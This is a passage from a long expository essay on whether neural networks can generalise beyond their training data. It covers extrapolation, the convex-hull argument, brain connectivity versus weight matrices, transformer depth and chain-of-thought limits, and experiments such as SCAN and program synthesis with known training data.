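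They then trained the same kind of network on the same examples, but replaced each input $x$ with the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$. The training error was again 0.3%, and so was the error from $\pi$ to $3\pi$. This works because every input from $\pi$ to $3\pi$ gives the same pair as an input inside the training range. For example, 7 gives the same pair as $7 - 2\pi$, or about 0.72. But choosing those coordinates meant assuming that the pattern repeats. If the polynomial had been the true rule, the same choice would have led to large errors outside the training range.

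Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on any method for choosing between two such rules. Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical gap between the rules inside the training range, $\sigma$ the size of the random noise in the examples, and $n$ the number of examples. Then for at least one of the two rules, the chance of identifying it correctly is no more than

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}}{2\sigma}\right)$$

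where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With a gap of 0.01, noise of 0.2 and 100 examples, this is $\Phi(0.25)$, or 60%, hardly better than a coin toss. With 10,000 examples it is over 99%, and the theorem no longer rules out much.

The theorem does have that restriction, which is stated in the paper. The sine experiment had no noise, so in principle the data did distinguish the sine from the polynomial, and the network failed because of its inductive bias. But if two rules agree exactly inside the training range, no amount of data from that range can distinguish them, with or without noise.

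A little data from just outside the training range can help a great deal. In 300 trials with the sine function, choosing among candidate representations by their accuracy on held-out examples from the training range picked the right one 81% of the time, while choosing by accuracy on a strip just past the edge picked it every time.

The same thing happens with real data. Kepler's third law relates a planet's year to its distance from its star and the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on 1,881 planets that orbit their stars at less than half the Earth's distance from the Sun, and tested it on 481 that orbit further out. Its error was 7% on planets like those it had trained on and 79% on the distant ones. Kepler's law is a straight line in the logarithms of these quantities, and fitting such a line gave an error of 3.8%. Giving the network the logarithms only reduced its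 error to 61%, because its predictions still did not continue in a straight line, so a suitable learner is needed as well as a suitable description of the problem.

### Inside and outside

People often summarise this argument by saying that networks interpolate but can't extrapolate. That claim depends on what counts as "between the examples", which is usually defined as inside their convex hull. For points on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them all.

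Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that on this definition the slogan is false. Suppose someone takes 199 examples and measures one thing about each. A new example has a 1% chance of setting a record, high or low. With 100 independent measurements, its chance of setting no record at all is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, and with 1,000 it is 0.004%. An example that sets any record lies outside the hull, and many that set none do too. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, the number needed before a new one will probably fall inside the hull is about

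$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

which for 100 dimensions is already 11 trillion. A photograph in the ImageNet collection consists of 150,528 numbers.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested whether networks interpolate among the features they have learned, rather than among raw pixels. They took a trained network's internal description of each picture, 512 numbers long, and picked 30 of the numbers at random. Even then, only about 1% of ImageNet's test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. Networks classify such pictures well, so they regularly succeed outside the hull.

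This shows that networks don't merely interpolate in the geometric sense, but it doesn't refute Marcus, whose claim concerns inputs that the source of the training data could not have produced. A new daytime photograph from the animal shelter lies outside the hull of the earlier ones, but it comes from the same source and is well within the support of the training distribution. The hull can also contain points far from every example, such as the centre of a ring when all the examples lie on the ring. Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that whether an input is inside the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will handle it.

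The support is also not always easy to judge, because what looks new in one description may be familiar in another, as 7 was once the network had sines and cosines. This easily misleads people about how well models extrapolate. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of materials and tested them on kinds of material left out of the training data, such as every compound containing a particular element. Most models, including quite simple ones, did well across more than 700 such tests. But when the researchers examined how the models represented the materials, they found that most of the test materials lay in regions the training data covered well. The models did badly mainly on tests with materials outside those regions, where more data or longer training helped little and sometimes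 hurt.

Both sides can cite this result. A model can still make good predictions for compounds containing an element missing from its training data if they behave like compounds it was trained on, and that is a useful kind of generalisation. But a high score on a test labelled "out-of-distribution" proves little until someone has checked how far the test examples lie from the training data, and the results of the few hard tests were much as sceptics would expect.

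### Where a good bias could come from

The proofs about identifiability apply to people as well, as Marcus pointed out in 1998. If 2 goes to 2, 4 to 4, 6 to 6 and 8 to 8, almost everyone expects 7 to go to 7, but the examples fit equally well with a rule that subtracts one from odd numbers. People choose the first rule because of their inductive bias. Marcus cites an experiment in which people learned linear, quadratic and exponential curves and continued them beyond the range they had seen, while a network could not. People have a better inductive bias for such problems, but the proofs don't show whether a network could acquire one as good.

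A network might also acquire such biases from extensive earlier training on other data. Aguilar and colleagues gave part of a sine wave to TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on a huge collection of data series. Without any sines or cosines supplied, its error beyond the training range was 9%, compared with 156% for the network trained from scratch. Presumably its pretraining data contained so many repeating patterns that it was biased towards continuing the curve as another one. Like any bias, this could lead to errors, and TimesFM still predicted a sine wave when the data came from the polynomial.

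The best general reply to the sceptics is that pretraining on vast and varied text widens the range of inputs an LLM's training covers, so fewer questions fall outside it, and also trains the model on how patterns tend to continue. A model trained on text in which people copy, reverse and alphabetise many kinds of things is much better placed to reverse SOC than a network trained only on ten-digit numbers. Marcus's experiment with background training is weak evidence against this, because it gave a tiny network only one extra task and no shared weights.

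Marcus argues that the world always has more unusual cases than the training data. His *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* gives the example of a self-driving car that crashed into an overturned double trailer. Phil Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, explained that such systems have no training pictures of trailers in that position, whereas a person would have seen that something big was in the road. Marcus concludes that generative AI will fail on anything far enough from its training examples.

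Without an independent measure of "far enough", no result could count against this claim, because a sceptic could call every success near the training data and every failure far from it. The measure can't be how odd a case looks to people, as the missing elements showed. Researchers can supply one by building the training data themselves, so that they know exactly what it contains.

### Skill and learning

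François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, objects to something more basic. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because anyone can buy skill. A programmer can write the solution in by hand, or a company can train a model on so many examples that little is left to work out. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out several details, its score on a range of tasks is the average of

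$$\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

The difficulty term increases as the test situations differ more from the training situations. A system that memorises answers therefore scores almost nothing, however many it memorises.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, illustrates the difference with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. If they started with the same knowledge and reached the same level, the second would score higher by Chollet's formula, but less than a hundred times higher, because the formula also counts the knowledge they started with. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career, and thinks current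 models are like the first, but to an even greater degree.

By this standard, high scores can show that a network is intelligent only if we also know what went into it. This condition is strict but sensible. A machine judged only by the tasks it can do could learn slowly and still do well, except where nobody could supply the data, as in a job that exists at only one firm.

An OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* suggests nearly the same definition, how efficiently a system turns experience into competence, and says that language models lag far behind people by this measure. But it says this does not make them much less dangerous, because their power to affect the world could keep rising rapidly.

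### What the sceptics say now

Marcus has changed his position little. He told Leah Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path* that a network can approximate a function without learning it. In his terms, it has something like a long list of even numbers but not the idea of an even number. In April 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and its results in mathematics, he wrote in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that LLMs still had weaknesses in planning, reasoning and generalisation. He wants to combine networks for recognising patterns with symbolic programs for reasoning. A model that writes and runs a program is already something of a hybrid, so its success would not clearly prove him wrong about networks alone.

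Yann LeCun co-authored the paper that undermined the "mere interpolation" claim, but he is also one of the best-known critics of LLMs. He objects mainly to what they train on. He argued in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had from text, and that text leaves out most of what a child learns about the physical world. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to found a company that would build systems able to understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. He expects these to be neural networks too, so he doubts the current approach to building them rather than neural networks in general.

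Sutskever's criticism is about learning itself. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, published on 25 November 2025, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this fundamental. He gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second, even though models of that generation did very well on hard tests. He suspects that companies, without quite meaning to, design their reinforcement learning around the tests they want to do well on. If the models also generalise poorly, they would do better on those tests than in practical use.

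One defence of networks is that people only seem to learn from little data, because evolution had already prepared them. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but their eyesight was already good enough at the age of five. He doesn't accept it for mathematics and programming, because people learn these well too even though they are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better general method of learning. This is plausible but not certain, because evolution may have given people abilities, such as language and planning, that mathematics also uses.

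Sutskever and LeCun seem to disagree about how much data people get. Sutskever says that a fifteen-year-old has had a tiny fraction of the data a model gets in pretraining, which is true of words. LeCun counts visual input, and by his count the child has plenty of data. Much of that input is repetitive, and nobody knows how much of it helps with learning algebra.

Sutskever still thinks machines could generalise as well as people, and he takes humans as proof that it can be done. He believes some principle of machine learning remains to be found, or at least made public. One possible obstacle he mentioned is that a human neuron may do more computing than people think.

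## Trained matrices and the wiring of the brain

Anatomical measurements show that much of what critics of neural networks say about the brain's wiring is wrong or only half right. These critics argue that a trained network is just a stack of matrices, whereas the brain is densely and hierarchically connected, and they see no reason why the network should do what the brain does. Sutskever's remark about neurons is a mild version of this common objection.

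### Counting the connections

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. That figure comes from four men's brains, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that such a small sample only places the male average between 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same method on five elderly women's brains and got an average of 67 billion. Nobody knows why the two results differ so much.

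Only about a fifth of these neurons are in the cortex, the folded outer sheet that perception, language and planning largely depend on. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts the number at 16 billion and cites other studies with averages from 10 to 21 billion. Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) estimated an average of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex (nearly all of the cortex) of five young men, and *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) gives about 150 trillion.

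How large a share of the other neurons does one neuron contact? A database entry, BioNumbers' *Average number of synaptic connections each neocortical neuron has*, gives 7,000 connections per neuron and 20 billion neurons. The share is then

$$\frac{7{,}000}{20{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.00000035$$

or about one in three million. With 164 trillion synapses and only 16 billion neurons, the answer is about one in 1.6 million. The true share is lower still, because some neurons have several synapses on the same partner. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, found rare pairs with up to 50.

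Neurons connect far more often with their neighbours. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, report more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, which five electron microscopes took about six months to photograph. Suppose that only 80,000 of the cells were neurons. That makes 6.4 billion possible connections from one neuron to another, so half a billion synapses could supply at most 8% of them. (The human sample had fewer of both, with 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. It was about a millionth of a brain, according to Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped*.)

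The evidence conflicts badly on how often neighbouring neurons are connected. Hellwig (2026) reviews two kinds of estimate in *Structural characteristics of local cortical networks wired by distance dependent connectivity rules*. When researchers stimulate one neuron and record from others nearby, they find that roughly 3% to 36% of pairs are connected, depending on the cells. *Sparse recurrent excitatory connectivity*, for example, reports 5% to 10% for several types of mouse neuron less than a tenth of a millimetre apart. Anatomists who estimate connections from how often the branches of two cells touch get about 80%. Hellwig says these figures can't all be right. He simulated flat sheets of 10,201 neurons under rules based on both kinds of estimate, and even the rule that allowed the most connections produced only slightly more than 4% of all possible ones.

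Connections in the brain look dense only when the units are whole areas of cortex. In *Distributed Hierarchical Processing in the Primate Cerebral Cortex* (1991), Felleman and Van Essen collected published findings on 32 areas involved in vision in macaque monkeys and counted 305 connections between them, 31% of the number possible. *Cortical High-Density Counterstream Architectures* (Markov, Ercsey-Ravasz and colleagues, 2013) describes a more systematic survey. Researchers injected 29 areas with tracers that travel backwards along nerve fibres, then looked for labelled cells elsewhere. They found 66% of the possible connections among those areas.

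Both results can be true because a link between two areas needs very few cells. Two areas with ten million neurons each count as linked if a thousand neurons in one each contact a thousand in the other, but that uses only one in 100 million of the possible connections between their cells. When Markov and colleagues left out links with fewer than ten labelled cells per injection, the figure fell from 66% to 53%. Also, only about 20% of all connections in the cortex run between different areas.

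The brain's areas form a loose hierarchy. Felleman and Van Essen arranged the visual areas in ten levels, according to the layers of cortex in which connections begin and end, but about 10% of the pathways and relationships did not fit neatly. Most pathways also run in both directions, so signals go down the hierarchy as well as up. *How deep is the brain?* (2023) argues that the brain is less hierarchical than people suppose, because every cortical area, high or low, also exchanges signals directly with areas beneath the cortex. Mendes, writing for the research organisation EBRAINS, describes a simulation of this arrangement in which a fast route below the cortex could guide simple responses, while harder tasks depended on the deep cortical network.

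In a weight matrix, by contrast, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, so two layers of 10,000 units have 100 million weights between them. Connecting every neuron in the cortex to every other would take $4 \times 10^{20}$ connections, a few million times as many as the cortex has. At the level of individual cells, the artificial network is therefore more densely connected than the cortex. It is also more strictly hierarchical, because its layers come in a fixed order.

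### What matrices can represent

The wiring of a brain can be written as a matrix, with a row and a column for each neuron and a zero wherever there is no connection. The fruit-fly model that predicted feeding movements was a matrix of this kind, with 139,255 rows and columns and zeros in more than 99% of its entries. Sparse wiring saves space and energy, but it doesn't allow a brain to compute anything that dense wiring couldn't, because any entry in a dense matrix can be set to zero.

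A matrix alone can do little, as the hundred layers that collapse into one showed. With a nonlinear step such as a ReLU in between, two matrices can do a great deal. In 1989 George Cybenko and others proved versions of what people now call the universal approximation theorem. Take any continuous function $f$ on a bounded region $R$ (including its edges), and any margin of error $\varepsilon$, however small. Then some network with a single hidden layer computes a function $N$ such that

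$$|f(x) - N(x)| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } R$$

The network that approximated $y = x^2$ by joining points on the curve with straight pieces shows why this is plausible. With pieces of length $h$, its error between the points is at most $h^2/4$. Pieces of length 0.02 therefore keep the error within 0.0001, and 100 of them cover the range from −1 to 1. Adding more units can split any piece that is too coarse.

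The theorem shows that suitable weights exist. It doesn't show that gradient descent would find them, although people sometimes cite it as proof that a large enough network could learn anything. It also sets no practical limit on the number of units. If a function of ten inputs needed 100 pieces along each of them, covering the whole region piece by piece would take $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, pieces. Networks need far fewer when the function has some structure they can exploit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. The theorem also applies only inside $R$, so it guarantees nothing about extrapolation.

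Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function in the same sense, so this ability alone is not a sign that human-level machine intelligence is near. The universal approximation theorem is an answer to the claim that matrices could never represent what a brain does with a given input, but it gives almost no information about what a network will learn.

### One pass through a fixed number of layers

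The theorem also assumes an input of fixed size, whereas a text can be any length. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a hard question passes through as many as an easy one. Researchers have asked which problems such a network can solve as the input gets longer.

Five cards start in the order ABCDE. Instruction S swaps the first two cards, and instruction R moves the last card to the front. Applying S, R, S gives BACDE, then EBACD, then BEACD. The same instructions applied as S, S, R give EABCD, so their order matters. The problem is to find the final order of the cards after a list of a thousand such instructions.

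A network without loops can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs instead of working through the list one at a time, since S followed by R is another way of rearranging five cards. It can then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand instructions take ten rounds, and a million take twenty. The number of rounds keeps growing with the list, but the network has a fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses combining rearrangements of five things as its example of a problem that a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve for every length in a single pass.

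That result depends on an unproved assumption, which most specialists accept, about a class of problems called TC⁰. These are problems that can be solved by circuits whose gates check whether enough of their inputs are on. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input's length, but the number of layers must stay the same. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) says that essentially all known results put transformers inside TC⁰ when they answer in one pass, and specialists believe that the card problem lies outside it. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives another likely example, deciding whether any route connects two points in a network, such as two stations on a railway map.

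The limit is less severe in practice than it sounds, because twenty rounds are enough for a million instructions and large models have many more than twenty layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a model can decide whether points are connected if its number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Making the layers wider is a poor substitute, since the width would probably have to grow impossibly fast. So for inputs of ordinary length, the bigger doubt is whether training would lead a model to combine instructions in pairs.

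Writing out intermediate steps, which researchers call chain of thought, removes the limit. If the model writes the order of the cards after each instruction, each new pass only has to apply one instruction to the last order it wrote, so a thousand instructions take a thousand easy passes. The written text works as a loop because each pass reads what earlier passes produced.

The gain depends on how many steps the model may write. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that it is small if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A number of steps proportional to the length is enough for problems like the one with the cards. If the number may grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, according to an earlier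 proof summarised in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). With no limit on the steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, and hence any computer program. It writes down each change to the machine's memory and looks back for the latest entry when it needs to read that memory.

Like the universal approximation theorem, these proofs show that suitable weights exist, but, as Merrill and Sabharwal warn, they do not show that a transformer can learn to use the steps well. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and does not correct its mistakes, it has only a 37% chance of getting a thousand steps in a row right. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so researchers can measure how well models learn to do this.

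People have a similar limit. In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that a neuron takes several milliseconds to respond, so a brain that recognises a face in half a second has time for only about a hundred steps in a row. People also have trouble following fifty card shuffles without writing anything down.

Still, the brain's feedback loops let it go on working without writing anything down, and they do more than prolong a calculation. *Layer 6 corticocortical neurons* lists what neuroscientists think feedback is for, including adding context to what the senses deliver and forming predictions. In "the old man the boats", most readers take "man" for a noun and have to go back. In the usual kind of LLM, the calculation for each word cannot use the words after it, so the model cannot revise what it computed at "man" when it reaches "the boats", and has to sort the sentence out at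 the later words. A lack of internal loops therefore limits what a network can compute in one pass. Writing out enough steps overcomes this limit, but takes time.

### What happens inside a neuron

An artificial unit computes one weighted sum and applies one simple nonlinear function to it. A real neuron has thousands of inputs spread over a tree of branches, and inputs that arrive close together on the same branch can strengthen one another before they reach the cell body. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to reproduce the output of a single neuron from a rat's cortex, millisecond by millisecond, and needed five to eight layers. When they removed the neuron's NMDA receptors, one hidden layer was enough.

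The neuron was a detailed computer model, so the result depends on how accurate that model is. Five to eight layers were enough to match it, but a better-designed network might need fewer. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat one LLM weight as equivalent to one synapse, as people often do when they compare the sizes of models and brains.

If this is the obstacle Sutskever had in mind, it increases the number of units a network needs but does not prevent the network from doing what a brain does. The experiment shows that ordinary artificial units can reproduce the extra computing. At a thousand units per neuron, 86 billion neurons would need nearly $10^{14}$ units, which is enormous but finite. An engineer who wants a machine to do what people do, without copying how they do it, might need far fewer.

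Much the same is true of spikes, the brief, all-or-nothing pulses that neurons send. Their exact timing can carry information. If a neuron can fire or not in each of ten successive milliseconds, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible patterns, but only eleven possible totals. A unit that outputs just the total would lose most of this information. But a network could use ten units, one for each millisecond, and lose nothing, so the difference is again one of efficiency, though it may be large. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, partly because most of its neurons are silent at any moment, whereas a single top-end AI chip can draw about 1,000 watts.

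### Learning while working

Brains change as they are used. *Fear learning induces synaptic potentiation between engram neurons* reports that when rats learned to fear something, the synapses between the neurons that store the memory became stronger. An LLM with frozen weights can keep new information only in its notes and the text in its context window.

Fixed weights limit what a network can learn after release. The results on written steps imply that a model with fixed weights and room to write could still compute anything a computer can. But some skills are hard to acquire from notes. A person can read a perfect description of how to ride a bicycle and still fall off. To teach a model a skill like that, the developers would have to train its weights further. Using matrices doesn't prevent this, since gradient descent can change them at any time, but it is hard to do without damaging older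 skills, and cheaply enough to do for every user.

### How much data people and networks need

The gap is widest in the amount of language each needs. Recordings of families suggest that a child hears somewhere between 3 and 12 million words a year, depending on the family, so 100 million by the age of ten is a generous figure. Most leading companies no longer say how much text their models train on, but Alibaba gave a figure for Qwen3, a model from 2025. It trained on 36 trillion tokens, the pieces into which models split text. At about three quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or

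$$\frac{27{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000{,}000} = 270{,}000$$

times as many as the ten-year-old has heard.

The comparison is a little unfair, since Qwen3 also learned 119 languages and a vast number of facts that no child knows. In the BabyLM competition, first held in 2023, teams train networks on no more than 100 million words, roughly as many as a child encounters. The better models pick the grammatical sentence from a pair more than four times out of five. This suggests that the extra text is needed mostly for knowledge and reasoning, and less for grammar. However, the small models are still far worse at conversation than a ten-year-old.

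LeCun pointed out that children also see. If a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second (a rough guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten), the child has taken in about 115 trillion bytes by sight. That is roughly equal to Qwen3's training text, which comes to about 144 trillion bytes at four bytes per token. But children born blind also learn to talk, usually with only modest delays, so sight cannot be the main reason people need so few words.

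Perhaps evolution supplied what the child's experience does not. Hellwig cites the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who argues that evolution must have done so with little information, because the genome is far too small to specify the brain's wiring in detail. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, or about 750 million bytes. Naming the target of each of 164 trillion synapses among 20 billion neurons would take about 700 trillion bytes, nearly a million times as much.

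So genes have to work with general rules. In Hellwig's sheets of neurons, the probability that one neuron connects to another at distance $x$ is

$$p = a\,e^{-x^2/2c^2}$$

where $a$ is the probability at distance zero and $c$ sets how quickly it falls. With $a = 0.8$ and $c = 3$, where the distance between neighbours is 1, a neuron has a 76% chance of connecting to the cell next door and a 0.3% chance of connecting to one ten places away. Two numbers settle the odds for all 104 million possible connections. Hellwig proposes that engineers use rules of this kind to design artificial networks.

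Innate structure of this sort is an inductive bias. It affects how much a brain has to learn from experience, but it doesn't allow a brain to compute anything that a network couldn't. Zador's argument is somewhat encouraging for engineers, because it implies that whatever gives people their head start has a fairly short description. I would give this only limited weight, because cells do a lot of work to turn genes into a brain, and even a short description can be very hard to find. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to find the right 750 million bytes.

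### Comparing activity in networks and brains

Despite these differences, trained networks and brains sometimes develop similar internal descriptions. Neuroscientists test this by showing the same pictures to an animal and to a network trained to recognise objects, then trying to predict each neuron's firing rate from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. For several years, models built this way have been among the best at predicting how neurons in the visual cortex respond. Nobody designed the networks to resemble a visual cortex in such detail, so the match suggests that learning to recognise objects leads quite different systems to develop some of the same features.

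The match is weaker under unfamiliar conditions. Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, recorded from seven macaques as the animals looked at 8,233 different pictures, and built predictions from eight networks. In the usual test, they held out a random quarter of the pictures and fitted the weighted sums on the rest. In the harder tests, they held out, for example, the quarter with the highest contrast or the most saturated colours. Accuracy on these pictures was between 20% and 66% of its usual level. The predictions tended to be worse the further the test pictures were from the nearest training pictures.

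Madan overstates the failure when he says, in Harvard SEAS's *Evaluating how brains generalize*, that such a model "breaks down completely" under new conditions. The 20% was the worst result, and accuracy here means a squared correlation, so the correlation was still about 45% of its usual size. Madan and colleagues also left the networks unchanged and fitted only the weighted sums to the monkeys' responses. The networks' original training probably included plenty of bright, saturated pictures, so the fault may lie in the step from the networks' features to the neurons. The study did not test whether the networks could still recognise what was in the pictures. It does show that a good score on randomly held-out pictures can make a network look more like a brain than it is.

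A larger model trained directly on brain activity did better. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching natural videos. They then froze the main part of the network and fitted the rest to new mice, again using only natural videos. The model predicted how the new mice's neurons would respond to moving dots, drifting striped patterns and visual noise, none of which had appeared in its training. For the striped patterns, 16 minutes of data from a new mouse made it as accurate as models trained on more than an hour of data from one mouse alone.

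The two studies differ in species, method and amount of data, so they don't show that more data would have kept the Harvard models from failing. Wang and colleagues' result is still evidence against the idea that a network trained on brain activity must fail when the type of picture changes. It is harder to say how new the striped patterns were, because natural videos are full of moving edges.

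## Experiments in which the training data are known

Nobody outside the companies that build the leading models knows exactly what those models were trained on, so when a model solves a problem that looks new, outsiders can't tell how close the nearest training example was. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) cites research that found heavy overlap between models' training data and two popular sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Testers can rule out copies by using problems that appeared after a model's training ended, but they still can't tell how different those problems are from the ones in the training data.

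Some researchers therefore generate all the training data themselves and train small networks on it from scratch. These networks usually handle new examples of a familiar kind, and they can handle new combinations of familiar parts if their training was varied enough. They do much worse on problems longer than any they trained on, and on rules they have had no examples of.

### The SCAN commands

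The best-known test of this kind is SCAN, a toy command language that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). A network has to translate commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random into training and test sets, networks got almost all the test commands right. They then removed every training command containing "jump" except "jump" by itself, which becomes JUMP. "Walk", "run" and "look" still appeared in all sorts of commands. A person who understands "walk twice" and "jump" has no trouble with "jump twice", but the networks got nearly all such commands wrong.

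Marcus's network failed in a similar way when all its training examples ended in 0. In the SCAN training data, "jump" appeared only on its own, and *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the errors to real regularities in the data, such as this one.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) questioned whether SCAN was necessarily a test of strong generalisation. A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), tested networks on new combinations of familiar words, such as "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the results gave considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation, but not enough to show that the networks had learned to combine words by rule.

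In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) solved the "jump" problem with a standard transformer by changing how they trained it. They gave it a long series of small puzzles in which the meanings of the words kept changing. "Jump" might mean WALK in one puzzle and LOOK in the next, so memorising its meaning didn't help. The network had to work out the meanings from a few solved examples that came with each puzzle, then apply them to a new command. The transformer got 99.27% of the "jump" commands wrong after ordinary training and 0.22% wrong after the new training.

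Lake and Baroni also compared a network with people. Twenty-five people learned an invented language from 14 examples. In one version, "dax" meant a red circle, "dax fep" meant three red circles, and "dax kiki lug" meant a blue circle followed by a red one. On new phrases, people gave the answer the rules required 80.7% of the time, and a network trained on similar languages did so 82.4% of the time. The network also made some humanlike mistakes, but this is less impressive because the researchers had deliberately put such mistakes into its training data.

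This result is good evidence against the claim that a neural network cannot combine words systematically. It is weaker evidence against the claim that networks are confined to their training data, since this one had trained on 100,000 similar puzzles. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the method fails if a new puzzle comes from a different distribution than the training puzzles. LLMs may have had a looser form of this training, because they too can learn a task from examples in their input. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a network which acquired this ability by training on many tasks could handle combinations of colours and animals missing from its examples.

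### New maps and new programs

Someone who has learned to find the shortest walking routes in New York can do the same in Paris, given a map (the comparison comes from *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving*). In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether small transformers can do something similar. They first trained a model on random walks around several street grids, from which it could learn which places were adjacent. They then trained it on shortest routes in one grid of 2,000 places and tested it on three other grids. Given a start and an end, the model had to write a list of directions, such as east, south, east. On the other grids, it found a shortest route more than 90% of the time when the route was no longer than those in its training.

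The model had already seen random routes through the test grids, but never a shortest route. It must therefore have learned something about finding short routes that did not depend on the particular places.

The model did much better when its training routes were more varied. With a small number of training routes, it scored 94% when every route joined a different pair of places, and 82% when the same number of routes covered fewer pairs, with up to 32 routes for each. The most important factor was how many of the training grid's places appeared in the training routes. If too few did, adding more pairings of the same places could not make up for the missing places.

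Voigt and colleagues set their models the harder task of writing a program from examples of what it does. Each program was a formula with at most six operations, such as sin(*x*) + *x*, and for each problem the models received 1,000 inputs with their outputs. The researchers listed about seven million of these programs, so they could measure how far any test program was from the training ones in behaviour (the shape of its graph) and in structure (how its formula is put together).

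At first they changed only how often different sorts of program appeared and left the support alone. Models that trained on a million programs with varied behaviour solved 30.5% of test problems selected in the same way, but only about 10% of problems selected in other ways. Models whose training programs varied in both behaviour and structure solved about 19% on every test. So variety made the models steadier when the distribution changed, though a model with specialised training still did better on its own speciality. (These percentages are better than they look. A model that wrote formulas at random would almost never match all 1,000 outputs.)

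Voigt and colleagues then held out the 20% of programs furthest from the middle of the collection, to test the models outside the support. The models solved 13.1% of problems both inside and outside the support when the held-out programs had new behaviour, but their success fell from 18.8% inside to 13.0% outside when the programs had new structure. A formula with an unfamiliar graph may still consist of familiar pieces, so whether it lies outside the training data depends on how one describes it, as with the sine wave.

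When the distribution changed, the problems the models solved were on average closer to the training programs than the problems they failed to solve. Voigt and colleagues suggest that the models retrieve and blend known solutions rather than building new ones from first principles. That may be right, but people also do better on problems that resemble ones they know, and this isn't usually taken to mean that people only retrieve.

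### New combinations of known operations

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported the most widely discussed failure on new combinations, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*. They trained small models to apply two operations to strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models had to do two operations in a row and write out the intermediate step.

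Two operations can be paired in four ways, counting the order. A model trained on three of the pairs got those three right every time. On the fourth, moving a letter twice, its written reasoning was correct but its final answer was right only 0.01% of the time. Zhao and colleagues think the models fall back on the most similar pair they know.

Another test used a model trained only to replace letters and then move them. When it had to do these operations in the opposite order, its answers were all correct but its written reasoning was always wrong. The order doesn't affect the result, since APPLE becomes CCYRN either way, so the model could answer correctly by repeating the steps in the order it was trained on. Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning of this kind is a "brittle mirage" that mostly reproduces patterns from the training data.

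Their evidence supports this for the models they trained. But those models were trained on only two operations in three combinations, which is extremely narrow, and another study suggests that this narrowness may cause much of the problem. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) gave networks three words in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by the first two words of another triple in the same pattern, and the networks had to supply the last word. For example, the answer to "cat dog dog, pen cup" is "cup".

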